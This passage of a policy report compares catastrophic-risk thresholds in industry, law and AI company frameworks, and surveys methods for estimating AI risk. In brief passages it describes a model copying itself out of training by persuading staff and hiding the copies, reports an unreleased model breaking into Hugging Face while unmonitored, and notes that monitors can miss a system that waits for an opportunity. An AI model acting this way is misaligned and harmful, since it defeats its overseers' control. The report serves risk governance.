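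This criterion amounts to a limit on VaR, with deaths in place of money. It requires a 99.98% probability that no accident in a given year kills 50 or more people. Like any percentile, it ignores how severe the outcomes beyond the threshold are. The chemical plant above meets it, because 150 accidents per million years is less than 200, and would still meet it if the gas release killed 50,000 people instead of 500. Analysts address this by setting limits for other death tolls too, which extends the single point into a line.

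In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took a different approach and compared reactors with the dangers people already face. Its safety goals concern two kinds of death:

- For people living within a mile of a nuclear plant, the average risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. Americans had about a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the goal works out to one in 2 million.
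- For people living within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other causes of cancer. That comes to about one in 500,000 a year.

Both goals are averages per person, so they don't treat one large accident as worse than many small ones. Suppose 1,000 people live within a mile of a plant. Accidents that killed one of them every 2,000 years would give the same average risk as accidents that killed all of them every 2 million years, though the two would look very different on an F-N graph.

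The NRC's goals also leave out harm other than death. The Fukushima disaster forced more than 100,000 people to leave their homes, but radiation killed almost nobody in the short term, so an accident like that would add little to either figure. Koessler and colleagues point out that the NRC uses the goals mainly to decide whether plants in general need new safety requirements.

### As low as reasonably practicable

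In Britain, a company that stays below the limit usually still has to do more. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, describe how analysts divide risk into three regions. Risks in the top region are unacceptable, and those in the bottom region are broadly acceptable. Risks in between are tolerable only if the company has made them "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. For a member of the public near a British nuclear plant, the unacceptable region starts at a one in 10,000 chance of death a year, and the broadly acceptable region starts at one in a million and covers anything lower.

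The duty goes back to the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. A company has to keep adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Suppose the owner of the chemical plant has already reduced gas releases to 20 per million years, and a new valve would halve that. The valve would prevent ten releases per million years, each killing 500 people, or 0.005 deaths a year on average. At the American price of $14.2 million per death, that is worth $71,000 a year. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the valve if it cost $100,000 a year. If the regulator considers a cost grossly disproportionate only when it exceeds ten times the benefit, the owner has to install the valve if it costs up to $710,000 a year.

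So ALARP can still involve putting a price on deaths, but it gives safety more weight than cost, and it allows this trade-off only for risks below a limit that no saving can justify exceeding. Unlike a VaR limit, ALARP also requires the operator of a plant already below its limit to look for affordable improvements.

Koessler and colleagues note complaints that the principle is vague, encourages too much caution and stifles innovation. British practice has also been less strict about large accidents than the graphs suggest. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, on sites with major accident hazards, quotes a principle that judgements about gross disproportion should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go". But according to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, its policy was not to enforce risk reduction when societal risk was the only concern. HSE instead expected companies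 to adopt cheap measures voluntarily.

### California and New York

California was the first American state to define catastrophic AI risk in law. Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, defines it as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's most advanced models will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring over 50 people, or in causing more than $1 billion of property damage or loss. The quotation is from AGORA's unofficial copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

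The harm has to come from a single incident, and the model has to have done at least one of three things:

- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user

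SB 53 excludes information that people could easily find elsewhere. It also excludes losses in the value of shares, which are what a bank's VaR for a share portfolio measures. A $10 trillion stock market crash would therefore not by itself count as a catastrophe under the law. Lost trade does not count either unless property was damaged or lost, so the law would exclude the losses of a shop that closed because its customers had lost their jobs.

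The single-incident rule also excludes serious harm that is spread across several incidents. If criminals used a model in 100 separate attacks that each killed 20 people, 2,000 people would die without any one attack reaching the threshold. Damage to nature counts only if it is also damage to property, so the loss of a wild species that nobody owned would not count.

New York adopted almost the same definition. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in 2025 set the threshold at 100 people. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that it brought key definitions into line with California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* therefore has the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, the same single-incident requirement, and the same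 exclusion for shares. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The two laws differ in how the definition of catastrophic risk might change. From 2027, a California department must review the state's definitions of a "frontier model" and its developers every year, but the review doesn't have to cover the definition of catastrophic risk. New York's new AI office will report annually from 2028 and can recommend changes to any part of the law.

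### The European Union

The EU's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" for dangers from the most capable general-purpose models. These dangers must significantly affect the EU market, either because of a model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how developers can meet the act's requirements, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it.

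Every signatory to the code has to assess four dangers: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also has to look for other risks, and the code's examples include risks to the environment, animal welfare, privacy and democratic processes, as well as the concentration of power. One feature that can make a risk systemic is that the harm would be difficult or impossible to reverse.

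This is much broader than the American definitions. It could cover an AI system that slowly gave one group control over a country's institutions without killing anyone, which neither SB 53 nor a purely financial measure would capture. But the code sets no minimum number of deaths or financial loss, so two companies could reasonably disagree about whether a particular danger is large enough.

The act does require measures against systemic risk to take both severity and probability into account, as Koessler and colleagues note. Under the code, a company estimates both, but it then defines its own risk "tiers" and decides what is acceptable. The research organisation METR has published a template to help companies write a framework under the code. The August 2025 version includes a step for deciding whether to accept a risk (METR, 2025), and in a later version the company compares its results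 with its risk tiers.

### The companies' own frameworks

OpenAI's threshold is much higher than California's. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, "severe harm" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or "hundreds of billions of dollars" in economic damage. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks would get enough attention, and that it also works on smaller ones. The framework focuses on harm that would be immediate or impossible to remedy, which makes gradual harm easy to miss.

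In May 2026 OpenAI added a document about its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI (2026) describes the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach and the new document as applying it to California and EU requirements. The new document's definition of systemic risk includes "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm". Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* puts the threshold at more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. If that is correct, OpenAI uses California's figures for legal purposes, while the thresholds in its *Preparedness Framework* are at least 40 times as high for deaths and 200 times as high for money.

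Those figures may soon change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI considered the *Preparedness Framework* a poor fit for the systems it was now building.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, defined a catastrophe in similar terms to OpenAI's, as large-scale devastation directly caused by an AI model, such as "thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage". The company rewrote the policy in February 2026, and its thresholds now mostly describe what a model can do. One covers help with known types of chemical or biological weapon, and a higher one covers help with new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as Covid-19.

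Google DeepMind also sets its thresholds by capability. In the September 2025 version of its framework, several apply when a model could lead to additional expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm takes probability into account, but the framework gives no figure for it. One threshold covers a more gradual kind of harm, from models that can manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour over many conversations.

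Few of the thresholds come with a justification. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, criticizes Anthropic's 2023 policy for this and asks why a threshold should be 10,000 deaths and not 100,000. She warns that a company could argue for a higher figure to put its own system in a lower risk category.

The American value of a statistical life, $14.2 million, gives a rough check on whether the death and damage thresholds in each definition match. California's 50 deaths come to $710 million, reasonably close to its $1 billion damage threshold. OpenAI's thresholds are further apart. If "thousands" starts at 2,000 deaths, those deaths come to about $28 billion, while "hundreds of billions" starts at $200 billion. By this measure, a disaster that destroyed property would have to be about seven times as bad as one that killed people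 to count as severe.

Kasirzadeh also objects to the requirement that a single model directly cause the catastrophe. Several models that are safe on their own could be dangerous in combination, and AI could contribute indirectly, for example through an arms race between countries. This objection applies less to SB 53, because a model only has to "materially contribute" to the harm. But the law's single-incident rule still excludes damage that builds up from many small events.

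### Five questions

| Criterion | Counts people outside the company? | Counts harm other than money? | Separates large disasters from far larger ones? | States a tolerable probability? | Covers gradual or irreversible harm, including harm to nature? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSE criterion | Yes | Yes, deaths | No, unless extended to a line | Yes, one in 5,000 a year | No |
| NRC safety goals | Yes | Yes, deaths | No | Yes, 0.1% of existing risks | Partly: slow cancers, but not damage to land |
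| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Yes | Yes, deaths and serious injuries | No | No | No, except sudden damage to property |
| EU code of practice | Yes | Yes, including health and rights | Not by number | No, companies decide | Yes, but without a measure |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Yes | Yes, deaths and grave injuries | No | No | Partly: irreversible harm |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes, including weapons risks | Partly, for weapons | No | No specific threshold |
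| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes, including manipulation | No | No | Partly: manipulation |

All of these criteria count harm to the public, and none is limited to money, so they avoid Koessler and Schuett's objection that VaR covers only an organisation's own financial losses. The objection about tail risks is harder to dismiss, because SB 53, for example, classes an accident that kills 51 people and one that kills 5 billion alike as catastrophic.

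OpenAI distinguishes "High" from "Critical" capabilities by what a model can do. A High model could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, while a Critical one could open up new ways. A company could place a model in either category without knowing whether the worst outcome would be thousands of deaths or billions.

### A severity threshold without a frequency

Suppose two companies each have a model that could help someone kill 60 people. One company puts the chance at one in 100 a year and the other at one in a million. If both risks are "foreseeable and material", California requires both companies to explain how they manage them, but neither has exceeded a limit. On an F-N graph, California's threshold is a vertical line at 50 deaths, with no maximum frequency.

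SB 53 can be defended for not setting an acceptable frequency of catastrophes, because its purpose is to make companies plan and report. Large developers have to publish a framework, assess catastrophic risks and tell the state about serious incidents. A low severity threshold is useful for this because it brings more dangers within the law, and nobody has to calculate a probability before the duties apply.

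The missing number matters more once a company has to decide whether to release a model. Both companies could release theirs, although one would be taking a risk 10,000 times as large. A regulator would find it hard to show that either had decided wrongly. It also couldn't add up the risks from all the companies and compare the total with what the public is willing to accept. If five developers each accepted a one in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe each year, and the risks were independent, the public would face a yearly chance of about one in 200.

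SB 53 may also discourage companies from setting numerical risk limits themselves. A large developer that fails to follow its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. An investigator could show much more easily that a developer had broken a promise to keep the risk of a particular disaster below one in 100,000 a year than a promise to keep it "acceptable".

Using the British line would not solve the problem either. For a disaster with 5 million deaths, the scale Koessler and Schuett have in mind, F = 10,000 / N gives a limit of one in 500 million a year. For human extinction, the limit is about one in 800 billion. HSE did not design its criterion for such events. By the rule of three, a company would need 1.5 billion years without a disaster to show from experience alone that it met even the less strict of these limits. It would have to rely on models and expert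 judgement, and even small errors in those would be larger than the limit.

### The case for risk thresholds

Koessler and colleagues distinguish two ways of deciding when an AI system is too dangerous. A risk threshold sets the highest acceptable probability of a given amount of harm, as an F-N limit does. A capability threshold requires extra safety measures once a model can do something specific, such as help a novice make a biological weapon.

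The main argument for risk thresholds is that they concern the harm itself, while a capability is only one of its causes. A model that can find software flaws could pose much less risk if it were available only to a few security companies instead of everyone, or if the world's software became better protected. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether a capability *could* cause large-scale harm, without asking how likely that was, which can make a threshold stricter than necessary.

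Risk thresholds also allow a company to compare different dangers. If it used only capability thresholds, it might stop at a one in 10,000 chance of a biological disaster and a one in 100 chance of an equally deadly cyberattack without noticing the difference. A number chosen in advance is also harder to explain away when a model is ready and a competitor is about to release one. Koessler and colleagues add that a risk threshold leaves companies free to find cheaper or better safeguards, whereas a rule naming particular safeguards could soon be outdated.

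Whoever sets a threshold still has to decide what period and how many dangers it covers. A limit on the risk over twelve months would fit a company's yearly planning, but it would miss a biological weapon that took several years to develop. American space regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and the blast during a rocket launch. They later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, close to the earlier total of 90.

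Many of the dangers AI poses existed before it, and for these Koessler and colleagues would usually count only the risk that a model adds. But if every company treats its competitors' models as part of the existing risk, each can describe its own contribution as small while the total risk keeps growing.

### The case for capability thresholds

The strongest objection to risk thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from. The relevant knowledge is also divided, since companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments know more about terrorists and the weak points in their countries' defences. A company can test a capability without most of this information.

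A risk threshold also gives a company a reason to produce a low estimate, much as JPMorgan's VaR limit made a lower VaR convenient. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors, or splitting the calculation among people who each see only one step. For a biological attack, one person might estimate the chance that someone gets the materials, and another the chance that they manage to release the weapon.

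Their recommendation is to use both kinds of threshold: companies should choose a tolerable risk, work out which capabilities would exceed it, and then rely mainly on tests for those capabilities. An example with invented numbers shows the steps:

1. A regulator will tolerate an increase of one in 100,000 a year in the chance of a biological attack that kills 1,000 or more people.
2. Analysts think that ten groups a year try to make a suitable weapon, and that a group with a working weapon has a one in 100 chance of killing that many.
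3. If a model raises each group's chance of making the weapon by p, it raises the yearly chance of such an attack by about 10 × p × 1/100, or p/10.
4. To stay within the limit, p can be at most one in 10,000.
5. Experts work out which kinds of help would raise a group's chances by more than that. Those become the capability threshold.

If there were 100 such groups, p would have to be ten times smaller. The company still has to deal with uncertain probabilities, but it does so once, when it sets the threshold, rather than in the rush before every release. Koessler and colleagues also want risk thresholds to inform decisions, but not determine them, until the estimates improve. This seems right for the calculation above, because every number in its second step is open to dispute.

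OpenAI's experience in 2026 gives both sides some support. In September, OpenAI announced that its model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The threshold led to stronger safeguards without OpenAI having to estimate how many attacks would follow or what they would cost. The company had already made a new kind of monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which took about 20% more computing, as Constantin reported.

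But an unreleased OpenAI model had by then broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the new monitoring was not running on that model because the company had underestimated what the model could do. Capability thresholds don't require predicting how often disasters will happen, but they work only if the company measures the capability correctly and in time. They also don't show how much risk remains once the safeguards are in place.

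Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to choose a tolerable level of risk, because the public bears the consequences. British regulators took this view of nuclear power decades ago. After Sir Frank Layfield's report on a proposed reactor, the Health and Safety Executive published its reasoning about tolerable risk because it thought people should have an accurate account of major industrial dangers. It later consulted the public before extending the approach to other industries. So far, AI companies have made this choice themselves each time they release a model, usually without stating a number.

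## How catastrophic AI risk is estimated without a record of losses

Anyone who sets a numerical limit on catastrophic AI risk needs a way to tell whether a company is within it. Past losses can't provide this, because no AI disaster on that scale has happened. Analysts instead describe how a disaster could happen and ask experts how likely each step is.

### Techniques from older industries

The ten techniques that Koessler and Schuett kept in their review mostly help describe risks. Koessler and Schuett gave priority to qualitative techniques because they expected the probability of an AI catastrophe to be especially hard to estimate, but they still thought companies should try to estimate it.

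Scenario analysis begins with a few driving forces, the events or trends that matter most to the question. A company combines them into several possible futures and asks what dangers each one would create. For example, an AI company might combine strong or weak competition with strict or loose regulation, which gives four futures. For the future with strong competition and loose regulation, it might ask which safety tests it would be tempted to skip. A company can also start from an emergency, such as a leaked model, and write a plan for it.

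This produces scenarios without probabilities. The technique includes no guidance on which driving forces to choose, so the result depends heavily on who takes part. Koessler and Schuett also found little evidence that scenarios developed this way come true. A company can still use them to prepare, as long as it doesn't treat them as forecasts.

The Delphi technique does produce numbers. It is a procedure for collecting expert judgements:

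1. The organisers send the same questions to a group of experts, for example about the chance that a planned model will be able to deceive its testers.
2. Each expert answers alone and gives reasons.
3. The organisers share the answers and reasons with the whole group, without names.
4. The experts revise their answers. The cycle continues until they agree or stop changing their minds, usually after two to four rounds.

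Anonymity makes it easier for experts to disagree with a famous colleague. But the procedure can take months, outside experts often need information that a company would rather keep secret, and the experts can all be wrong even if they agree at the end.

Bow tie analysis shows which causes and consequences of an unwanted event have no safeguard. The analyst writes the event in the middle of a page, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, and adds the safeguards for each. Suppose the event is that a model copies itself to outside computers during training. One cause might be that the model persuades an employee to give it access, and a rule that two people must approve any access would help prevent this. One consequence might be that nobody notices the copy, and an automatic search for copies would limit the damage.

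The diagram's weakness is that it treats each path separately. A model that could deceive employees might get past the approval rule and also hide its copies from the search, but the diagram would show the rule and the search as independent safeguards. The diagram would also be useful to an attacker, so the company has to protect it.

The other seven techniques have narrower uses:

| Technique | What it produces | Where it breaks |
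|---|---|---|
| Fishbone method | The causes of an event, found by repeatedly asking "why?" | Misses feedback between causes |
| Typologies and taxonomies | A sorted list of risks that exposes gaps | Slow to build and rarely complete |
| Causal mapping | A map of how causes affect one another | Usually gives no probabilities |
| Cross-impact analysis | The chance of each event if another one happens | Simulations can neglect extreme outcomes |
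| System-theoretic process analysis | Ways that controls can fail even if every part works | Complex, with no standard procedure |
| Checklists | Prompts for routine decisions | Cover only dangers that someone has already listed |
| Risk matrices | A ranking by likelihood and severity | Put very different risks in the same cell |

### From a path to a probability

Engineers in the nuclear and aerospace industries also quantify the paths to harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) adapts this approach to AI. It multiplies three quantities: how often someone or something starts down a path to harm, the probability of reaching the end, and the amount of harm that results.

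In an example with invented numbers, terrorists make 20 attempts a year to release a dangerous pathogen, each with a 0.1% chance of success. The chance of at least one successful attack in a year is 1 − 0.999<sup>20</sup>, or about 2%. If an AI model doubles each attempt's chance of success to 0.2%, the yearly chance rises to about 4%.

Few experts could say with any confidence whether a terrorist group's chance of carrying out a biological attack is 0.1%, so analysts split the estimate into steps. For example, the group might have a 10% chance of obtaining a pathogen, a 5% chance of growing enough of it if they obtain it, and a 20% chance of releasing it effectively if they grow enough. Multiplying the three gives 0.1%. The steps also help analysts decide what to test in an AI model. If the model could help only with growing the pathogen, a test of that skill would be far more informative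 than a general biology exam.

Experts then give a range for each step, and a computer combines the ranges by Monte Carlo simulation. It draws a value for every step, multiplies them, and repeats this thousands of times. If each step's true probability is equally likely to be half or double the best guess, and the errors are independent, there are few enough combinations to work out by hand:

| Steps at double the best guess | Probability of this combination | Chance of at least one attack in a year |
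|---|---|---|
| Three | 12.5% | 14.8% |
| Two | 37.5% | 3.9% |
| One | 37.5% | 1.0% |
| None | 12.5% | 0.25% |

The average is 3.7%, nearly twice the 2% from multiplying the best guesses, because doubling a probability raises it by more than halving it lowers it. An analyst who used only the best guesses would therefore understate the risk.

But the errors may not be independent. Experts who overestimate how hard laboratory work is could give estimates that are too low for all three steps. If the errors all go in the same direction, only the first and last rows are possible, and the average rises to about 7.5%.

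The last quantity is harm. Suppose nine out of ten successful attacks each kill 1,000 people and cost $5 billion, and the tenth kills 100,000 and costs $500 billion. Without AI's help, the long-run average is 218 deaths and about $1.1 billion a year. With it, both figures double. Deaths and costs are best reported separately, because a reader can't work out the number of deaths from a total in dollars.

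### Nine models of cyberattacks

The research organisation SaferAI has tried the method on a large scale. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models, each for a particular kind of attacker, target and attack method. The attackers range from amateurs who send fraudulent emails to states that spy on other governments. Each model multiplies the number of attackers by the number of attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a successful attack.

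The researchers estimated an attack's chance of success by dividing it into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups hackers' actions into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network or stealing passwords. They used expert reviews and data on past attacks to set a baseline without AI. They then asked how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve a particular task from one of two cybersecurity benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. When a new AI model comes out, an analyst can use its benchmark score to find a new estimate of the risk.

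Collecting these estimates takes a lot of experts' time. A single scenario with ten quantities and five levels of AI capability can require 50 estimates from each expert, all with ranges and reasons. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part in a Delphi study of one scenario, in which criminals hold small companies' data to ransom. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five experts with different backgrounds. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

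The simulation drew all the quantities in each run from the same expert. This was sensible because it preserved the tendency of experts who are pessimistic about one step to be pessimistic about others.

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher with the best AI systems of October 2025 than without AI, and much higher still with a hypothetical system that could solve every benchmark task. In some scenarios AI increased expected damage mainly by adding attackers, and in others by making each attack more likely to succeed or more damaging.

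In the remaining two scenarios, state espionage and ransom attacks on large companies, AI appeared to lower the risk. The explanation in the simulated experts' responses was that the AI tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues also found that the baseline ranges were often lopsided, with a long tail of severe outcomes, while the simulated experts' ranges that replaced them were narrower and more symmetrical. This cut off part of the tail and lowered the average, so some of the apparent improvement came from leaving out extreme outcomes, much as a percentile does.

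The human experts gave higher estimates of risk than the simulated ones. The two groups' probabilities differed by only 6% on average, but the simulated experts' figures for quantities without an upper limit, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. In the one scenario that both groups assessed, the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as large. If the language model's figures were similarly low elsewhere, the other eight results are too low.

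Several simplifications affect the estimates in other ways. The models assume attackers have full access to an AI system's dangerous abilities, without safeguards, and leave out improvements in defence. They also treat each step as either succeeding or failing. Koessler and Schuett had doubted for this reason that trees of yes-or-no events could provide deep insight into AI catastrophes on their own. The results measure harm only in dollars, although a cyberattack on a hospital or power station can kill people.

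The models also can't estimate the risk of an entirely new kind of attack. If amateurs have never attacked the control systems of a uranium plant, the baseline is zero, and the estimate stays at zero whatever increase it is multiplied by. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that experts who disagree can point to the estimate they think is wrong, which is hard to do with a claim that AI "significantly" increases risk.

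### Bands instead of precise probabilities

Another way to handle doubtful estimates is to make them coarser. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) starts from probabilistic risk assessment, which the nuclear industry uses to trace the sequences of failures that could damage a reactor core. Engineers can combine known failure rates for pumps and valves, but analysts can't easily break a modern AI system into such parts, and the system may also fail in a way nobody anticipated.

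In the version for AI, assessors first examine a system's capabilities, its knowledge of dangerous subjects and its access to the outside world. They trace paths from each of these to harm in society, and also work backwards from harms. For each path, they choose a range for likelihood and another for severity instead of exact figures. A range may span a factor of ten, such as one in 1,000 to one in 100. The assessors record their evidence and assumptions, and a software workbook combines the results into a report card.

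As Murray and colleagues describe it, the suggested formula for likelihood is:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

The first term is hard to estimate because testers who fail to get a dangerous answer from a model may not have asked in the right way. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore treat test results as a minimum for what a model can do, so a test that finds no dangerous answers doesn't justify setting the term to zero.

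Bands suit this kind of evidence, because experts who can't agree on 0.2% or 0.6% can often agree on a band that includes both. But multiplying the terms quickly increases the uncertainty. If each of the three terms has a band that spans a factor of ten, their product can vary by a factor of 1,000. A regulator whose limit fell inside that range would not know whether a company had met it.

The paths also suit some dangers better than others. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes in words a path for each of six dangers, from its source through an event to the consequences. For a biological weapon, the source is a model that can help to make one, the event is the weapon's release, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Three of the other dangers are a gradual loss of control over AI, environmental damage and conflict between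 states, and it is harder to say when any of these has happened. Murray and colleagues don't claim that their method works for diffuse harms that build up through society over time, such as disruption of the labour market.

### Writers and underwriters

All these methods leave out disasters that nobody has thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) treat this as the main obstacle to estimating AI risk, ahead of the lack of probabilities. They divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but that haven't happened, and those that nobody has imagined. An analyst who relies on past losses uses only the first group. Their proposal is meant to move as many events as possible from the third group into the second.

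Terrorism insurance in the United States is a precedent for estimating catastrophic AI risk without a record of losses. In 2024, the federal programme that supports this insurance asked insurers to work out what they would owe for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The request specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the direction of the wind.

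Carpenter and colleagues would turn such exercises into a permanent process:

1. A team of writers produces detailed accounts of possible AI catastrophes, including what caused them and what might have limited the damage.
2. Insurance underwriters, working independently of the writers, estimate the probability of each account and the losses it would cause.
3. Decision-makers combine the estimates into summary figures.
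4. The process repeats, and each round informs the next.

They describe the total loss with a model from insurance. If N is the number of catastrophes in a period and Z<sub>i</sub> is the loss from each one, the total is:

X = Z<sub>1</sub> + Z<sub>2</sub> + … + Z<sub>N</sub>

The average total loss from catastrophes is the average number of catastrophes multiplied by the average loss from each. Both averages leave out any catastrophe that the scenario writers miss, so an estimate based only on history is too low when the worst events haven't happened yet. Writing scenarios can also reduce exaggerated fears, because underwriters may give a frightening story a low probability once they see everything that would have to go wrong.

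Separating scenario writing from probability estimation makes sense, because writers who also had to estimate probabilities might discard strange ideas early or become attached to their own stories. But it doesn't give underwriters any data. They would have to estimate both losses and probabilities, and the Atlanta exercise is a precedent only for estimating losses, because insurers were asked how much the bomb would cost them and not how likely it was.

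Detail can also mislead underwriters, because people often find a detailed story more believable even though every added detail makes it less probable. The chance of a radioactive bomb exploding on a particular street corner at 11 a.m. on a given Tuesday is practically zero, but the chance of one exploding in some American city is larger. Underwriters would have to decide how broad a class of events each story represents, and that choice could change the estimate as much as anything in the story.

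### What an average hides

Several of these methods end with an average. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, make the average their definition and describe AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a stated period:

R = Σ L(ω) × p(ω)

Here ω is a possible outcome, L(ω) is the harm it does and p(ω) is its probability. Unlike a bank's VaR, the formula counts harm to anyone and has no percentile cut-off, so it includes even the least likely outcomes. But L(ω) has to be a single number, so someone must decide how many dollars of damage are as bad as one death.

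CENTRY is a proposed system for keeping R within a budget while an AI system is in use. It predicts how the AI system will interact with its surroundings and compares the prediction with what happens. It uses the differences to infer whether the data, the hardware or the model is the likely source of danger, and it can then restrict that component. Banerjee and Raju prove that CENTRY keeps R within the budget under stated assumptions.

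CENTRY doesn't observe R, L or p directly. This matters most for catastrophes, because surprising behaviour is often harmless, and a dangerous system might behave just as predicted until it has an unusual opportunity to do harm. A monitor that learns from ordinary interactions can miss that danger, just as a bank's model fitted to ordinary trading days can miss the risk of a catastrophic loss.

Even a perfect estimate of R would have the same weakness as the averages in the American nuclear safety goals. R would be 100 deaths a year both for a hazard that kills 100 people every year and for one with a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing 100 million.

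SaferAI's simulations can hide the worst outcomes in a less obvious way. They produce a distribution that looks like the loss distribution from which a bank calculates VaR, but it shows the experts' uncertainty about *average* yearly harm. Suppose every expert is certain that there is a 1% yearly chance of 10,000 deaths and no other danger. The average is 100 deaths a year, so the distribution shrinks to a single point at 100, even though every year has either no deaths or 10,000. Every percentile of that distribution is therefore 100, while the 99.5% VaR of actual yearly deaths is 10,000.

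"We are 90% confident that expected yearly damage is below $1 billion" is a claim about an average, so it is compatible with a real chance of a $1 trillion loss. It is easily confused with "There is a 90% chance that damage this year will be below $1 billion", which is about the damage in a single year. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that damage per attack probably has a heavy tail and that experts find it hard to allow for this in their heads. They suggest modelling the tail separately, and note that decision-makers may prefer the probability that harm exceeds a given amount.

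### Value at risk and expected shortfall in deaths

With L as the number of people who die in a year instead of a sum of money, the pathogen illustration gives these results:

| Measure over one year | Without AI's help | With AI's help |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one successful attack | 2% | 4% |
| Average deaths | 218 | 436 |
| VaR at 99% | 1,000 deaths | 1,000 deaths |
| Expected shortfall at 99% | About 21,000 deaths | About 41,000 deaths |
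| Chance of 100,000 or more deaths | 0.2% | 0.4% |

AI has doubled the chance of the worst attack, but VaR stays at 1,000 deaths, so counting deaths instead of dollars doesn't make VaR reflect the change. Expected shortfall does reflect it, and almost doubles. The last row is one point on an F-N curve and is the easiest to compare with a regulator's limit.

Researchers can also score each of a language model's answers for harmfulness and calculate the VaR and expected shortfall of the scores. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* does something similar. It estimates the chance that each test query produces a harmful answer, measures how the highest of these chances rises as queries are added, and extends the trend to larger numbers of queries. The riskiest query in a million lies at roughly the 99.9999th percentile, so forecasting its risk amounts to forecasting a VaR at an extreme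 confidence level. Harmfulness scores don't measure deaths, which also depend on who reads the answers and what they do with them.

Expected shortfall in deaths answers both objections that led Koessler and Schuett to reject VaR, because it counts people outside the company and reflects how bad the worst cases are. But the inputs are still guesses. In the illustration, one in ten successful attacks kills 100,000 people. If the true figure were one in 100, expected shortfall without AI's help would fall from about 21,000 deaths to about 3,000. The calculation also omits any path that nobody described, and it omits harms such as a gradual loss of control over institutions unless someone finds a way to measure them.

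### How accurate have expert estimates been?

Koessler and Schuett's review of the evidence found that the Delphi technique is usually more accurate than an average of separate opinions or an ordinary group discussion, both for short-term forecasts and for quantities that researchers can look up. They found only one study of its long-term accuracy, in which participants considered 18 possible developments in the American mental health profession over 30 years. The participants were right about whether 14 of them would happen, and their timing for those was off by about one to five years.

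This is a respectable record, but a profession that changes slowly and has a long history is fairly easy to forecast. Koessler and Schuett warn that experts find unprecedented events especially hard to forecast.

SaferAI's Delphi study shows how difficult the task is even for specialists. One expert's estimate for attackers with AI was only a third of the baseline for attackers without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. The researchers also checked whether experts whose answers were far from the group's gave wider ranges, as they should if they take disagreement seriously. Some did, but others hardly widened theirs. These checks can't show whether the group as a whole was right.

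In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert predictions, published a larger survey on AI and biological risk, covering 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong track records. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems, and fell back to 0.4% if AI models also had safeguards and orders for synthetic DNA had to be screened.

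Most of the experts did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested this and found that a model released in April 2025 already matched the virologists. Those experts were off by at least five years, and by their own reasoning the higher estimate already applied.

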